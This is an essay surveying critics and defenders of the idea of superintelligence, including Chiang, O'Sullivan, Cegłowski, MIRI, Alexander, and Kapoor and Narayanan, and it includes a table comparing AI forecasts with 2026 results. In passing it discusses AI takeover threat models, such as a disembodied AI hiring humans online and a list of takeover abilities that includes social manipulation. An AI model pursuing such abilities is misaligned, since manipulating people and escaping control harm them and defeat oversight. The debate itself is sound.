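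In a later New Yorker essay, which the University of Notre Dame summarizes, Chiang attacks the claim that software can keep improving itself. One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. A compiler that makes programs faster can compile its own code and become faster too, but doing this again produces the same result, so the improvement stops. This is true of any program that applies a fixed method to itself, but an AI that did research would be looking for new methods.

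In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. Globaia's guide to these movements repeats a line they quote from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected technologies amounting to "scientific 'future magic'". Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, but a system meant to do everything has no such description, so nobody can test it properly. If they are right, this makes general AI more dangerous, but it doesn't show that general AI is impossible. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among researchers who dispute the motives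 behind claims about AGI and, as a separate question, the scientific standing of those claims.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, promises endless growth, and offers an escape from ordinary limits, including death. Becker also says that exponential trends always end and that brains aren't much like computers. Whether he is right about these depends on the evidence about the limits of hardware and about whether silicon can do what neurons do.

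In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that it turns practical questions about workers, bias and surveillance into puzzles about future minds. While governments debate extinction, software directs Amazon's warehouse workers and monitors their bathroom breaks. O'Sullivan prefers to think of intelligence as embodied and tied to a particular place, which conflicts with the claims that it belongs to a program and needs no body. He describes this view but doesn't argue for it.

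O'Sullivan also says that the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because money goes to the people who make it and away from other kinds of AI. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with calling superintelligence a myth. If enough money can bring about what they predict, then superintelligence is possible, and his real complaint is that nobody consulted the public.

Philip Ball made a similar argument in Prospect in October 2026, after the young researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Ball was dismayed that hardly any journalists asked why insiders should count as the experts. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He also calls AGI scientifically meaningless, because its proponents define it to include whatever machines might do profitably and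 leave out empathy. He considers the real successes to be systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold, but that view was already out of date when he wrote, as general models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems that autumn.

The historian Jill Lepore's 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, asks why some rich men want machines to govern. She told the journalist Chris Hedges that it isn't specifically about AI, and it attacks none of the seven claims. Lepore goes back to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, whose members wanted engineers to replace politicians and numbers to replace people's names. Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, was one of the movement's leaders in Canada, but he died when Musk was two, so any influence must have been indirect. Lepore's better evidence is what the executives say about themselves, including their fondness for a narrow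 range of science fiction. She thinks they read H. G. Wells, a socialist who wrote against empire, as an instruction manual for conquering other planets.

### Inside and outside arguments

Cegłowski distinguishes two ways to judge a strange idea. Suppose people in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the *inside view* considers their arguments, while someone taking the *outside view* considers the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison. A person might find no flaw in the arguments and still reasonably conclude that these people belong to a cult.

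He uses both against superintelligence. From the inside, he argues that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, so great intelligence doesn't bring control over less intelligent creatures. This counts against the claim that a mind without a body can act powerfully on the world. He also says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a chip, which counts against the idea that a single mind can do without a civilization.

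Viewing the belief from the outside, he calls it "Religion 2.0", with a god that believers plan to build themselves. He also accuses technology leaders of "AI cosplay", because they seem to him to be working through Bostrom's list of abilities that an AI would need to take over the world, such as strategy and social manipulation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, answered point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to do it. MIRI replied to the outside arguments that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at the results to tell them apart. It added that insults work equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, while a proof that the clown's sum implies 0 = 1 works only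 against the one who is wrong. MIRI thinks surface impressions are some evidence, but should count for little once people have heard the arguments.

That is good advice for someone who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Cegłowski says he often can't. When he was younger, late-night radio shows persuaded him that a UFO was about to abduct him.

Suppose a man hears 100 strange doctrines, only one of which is true. The argument for the true one has a 90 percent chance of convincing him, and the argument for each false one has a 30 percent chance. On average, he will be convinced by 0.9 true doctrines and 29.7 false ones, so a doctrine that convinces him has only about a 3 percent chance of being true. He therefore has good reason to consider outward signs too, such as the believers' robes. If he got better at checking arguments, so that each false one had only a 1 percent chance of convincing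 him, the 3 percent would rise to 48 percent.

Outside arguments deserve the most weight where nobody can check the inside ones. Cegłowski's opening example shows this. In 1945 physicists wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. It sounded mad, but they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it wouldn't happen. Cegłowski thinks the study of minds is still at the stage of alchemy, so nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence. His argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now. There is still no theory of intelligence, but researchers can measure how much chips improve, how well AI does research and how many protein designs work.

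MIRI objects that outside arguments would also have dismissed the Wright brothers. That is true, but a person who bet against every inventor of a flying machine would have won nearly every bet before 1903. Whether that was a good policy depends on how bad the one loss was.

### Chiang, Alexander and the genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was a bad reason to believe in the ring, but later chemists showed by other means that benzene is ring-shaped.

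The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accused Chiang of something like this in a blog post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody takes this as evidence that black holes don't exist. Similarly, the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't prove that engineers will never build one. He also distrusted the idea that executives are *projecting*, or unconsciously attributing their own traits to something else. He described amateur therapists who tell a woman that her fear for her children reflects her own hidden hatred, and then discover that her husband really is abusing the children. To show how easy such explanations are to invent, he suggested that Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them because star physicists swallow university budgets.

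Chiang argues that only capitalism is a danger, because capitalism exists and superintelligence doesn't. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) replies that this doesn't follow, because something that doesn't exist yet can be dangerous later.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed that Chiang was using AI to criticize capitalism, not the other way round. On that reading, Chiang's essay could be entirely right without being evidence about AI. Chiang's one remark about AI itself was that the concept of superintelligence is so vague that it could as easily mean a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. But if a superintelligence could take any form, we have no particular reason to expect a harmless one.

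The origin of a claim matters when the claim is the only evidence available. A used-car dealer will say that a car runs well whether or not it does, so his word shouldn't change a buyer's opinion of the car. It doesn't give her a reason to think the car is broken either, and if she can test-drive it, she no longer needs to consider his motives. Likewise, an executive's interest in selling AI is a reason to ignore his predictions, but not to believe the opposite.

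### Is it from Silicon Valley?

Alexander also said that Chiang had the geography wrong, and he was mostly right. Turing wrote his 1950 paper in Manchester. Good was working in and around Oxford when he described the intelligence explosion. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* in Pittsburgh, Vinge taught in San Diego, and Kurzweil ran companies in Massachusetts. Legg and Hutter worked on universal intelligence in Switzerland, and Bostrom wrote his book at Oxford.

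The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, says that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling self-improving machines since the 1960s. But the best-known advocate at that time was an English statistician. O'Sullivan points instead to the RAND Corporation and the nuclear strategists of the 1950s. He also says that von Neumann predicted machines that improve their own design, but in the recollection he relies on, von Neumann talked about accelerating technology in general.

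Silicon Valley played a larger part in the idea's history than Alexander allows. Moravec took his doctorate at Stanford. Yudkowsky's institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel soon began funding it, years before Bostrom's book came out. Dettmers traces the idea to both Oxford and the Bay Area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all now headquartered there, and O'Sullivan is right that Bostrom's book found its most powerful readers among the people who fund such companies.

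Some of the sharpest critics also come from Silicon Valley. Lanier worked there for years, and Kelly helped found *Wired*, the magazine that did most to celebrate the area. The phrase "Silicon Valley myth" describes fairly well who funds and spreads the idea, but it is misleading about who thought of it.

### Faith and forecasts

If belief in superintelligence is a faith, believers' predictions should either be too vague to check or fail without changing anyone's mind. There is some evidence for this. O'Sullivan notes that since the mid-twentieth century people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the cybernetic totalists Lanier described expected the great change in about 2020.

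Recent forecasts look very different. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
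| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. He says events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had thought absurdly fast.

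Todd co-founded a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he published his predictions in advance, and he reports the bad ones, including a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. In 2017 Kelly called belief in superintelligence a cargo cult, comparing believers to islanders who waited decades for aircraft to return with goods. That comparison is hard to defend when Todd reports his bad predictions and some of the advances believers expected have come early.

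The results are weaker evidence for the idea of superintelligence as pure software. Todd based his forecasts on bigger training runs, more learning from trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and better agents. Most of these use enormous amounts of hardware. Someone who believed none of the seven claims, but expected companies to keep buying chips, could have made the same predictions. A FrontierMath score also doesn't show that software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, or that reasoning can replace experiments.

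In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the people who fear AI have been wrong in almost all their predictions. Todd's figures suggest otherwise about the speed of progress. Mock's point about politics is more convincing. He says these people spent years warning governments about a decisive technology without considering what governments would do to get it.

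MIRI's 2017 reply to Cegłowski also partly answers the charge that nothing would change believers' minds. MIRI lists five propositions and says that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that self-improvement could double a system's abilities in a time closer to weeks than to years, and economists are now trying to measure something close to this. Listing these propositions is easier than giving one up would be, but people who believe a UFO is coming don't usually say what would change their minds.

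### Who gains from the story?

AI companies gain from the belief that they are about to build something of unlimited value. O'Sullivan cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and the company's estimated $500 billion valuation, and argues that normal business measures seem irrelevant to investors in humanity's last invention. Fear of AI can also help these companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says those who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Marcus agrees that the warnings worked as free publicity, though he thinks most of the people who gave them meant well.

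But the story also works against the companies' interests. O'Sullivan says that it helps them avoid regulation, then describes a 2023 American executive order that placed its strongest obligations on the largest and most capable models, which are made by the companies that supposedly benefit from the story. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the burden was brief, but it is still odd that a strategy for avoiding regulation would lead to any. The warnings also lead employees to resign publicly, as Coxon did. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, which is hard to explain as a way to sell Google's products.

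O'Sullivan's strongest evidence that money comes first is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees who had been recruited with a mission to save humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them all jobs, and Altman was back within days. The episode is good evidence about who controls OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence is near, since the same thing could have happened if it were a year away.

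The charge of self-interest also fits some of the seven claims much better than others. A company that sells AI gains if customers think its programs can reason their way to new medicines, but not if they think the programs might take over the world. Nobody raising money for data centers wants investors to believe that software can improve itself greatly without new hardware. If the companies had invented a story purely to suit themselves, it would probably have been that intelligence requires a great many chips, which is also consistent with how they spend their money.

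### Rapid progress without the superintelligence frame

Most of the critics who call superintelligence a myth also doubt that AI will improve very much. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the idea of superintelligence without sharing that doubt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society changes will depend on how fast people and organizations do.

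Kapoor and colleagues draw a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. People who take only the potential seriously are "technological determinists", who expect a superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously want to protect existing professions and rules from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For instance, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know which parts of a trial could safely be faster.

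Kapoor and colleagues give Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a few years as their example of determinism. It fits only partly, because Amodei rejects an instant transformation and names some of the same obstacles they do. They disagree with him about how much a very capable AI could do to remove those obstacles, and therefore about whether a mind without a body can act powerfully on the world. They also have doubts about self-improving software, because the agents they tested on open-ended research did badly. They plan to keep running such tests on newer models.

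So far the economy has behaved much as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. The commentator Richard Hanania says in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid progress in AI have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that growth, jobs and daily life have changed so little. Todd also finds no large effect yet on economic output or employment, but he had predicted this, so the absence of upheaval in 2026 doesn't favour either side. Their predictions would differ if AI became able to do nearly all the work of a drug company or a chip manufacturer. Kapoor and colleagues would expect people and institutions to largely determine how long the trials, permits and construction took, while a determinist would expect the AI to find a way around these constraints.
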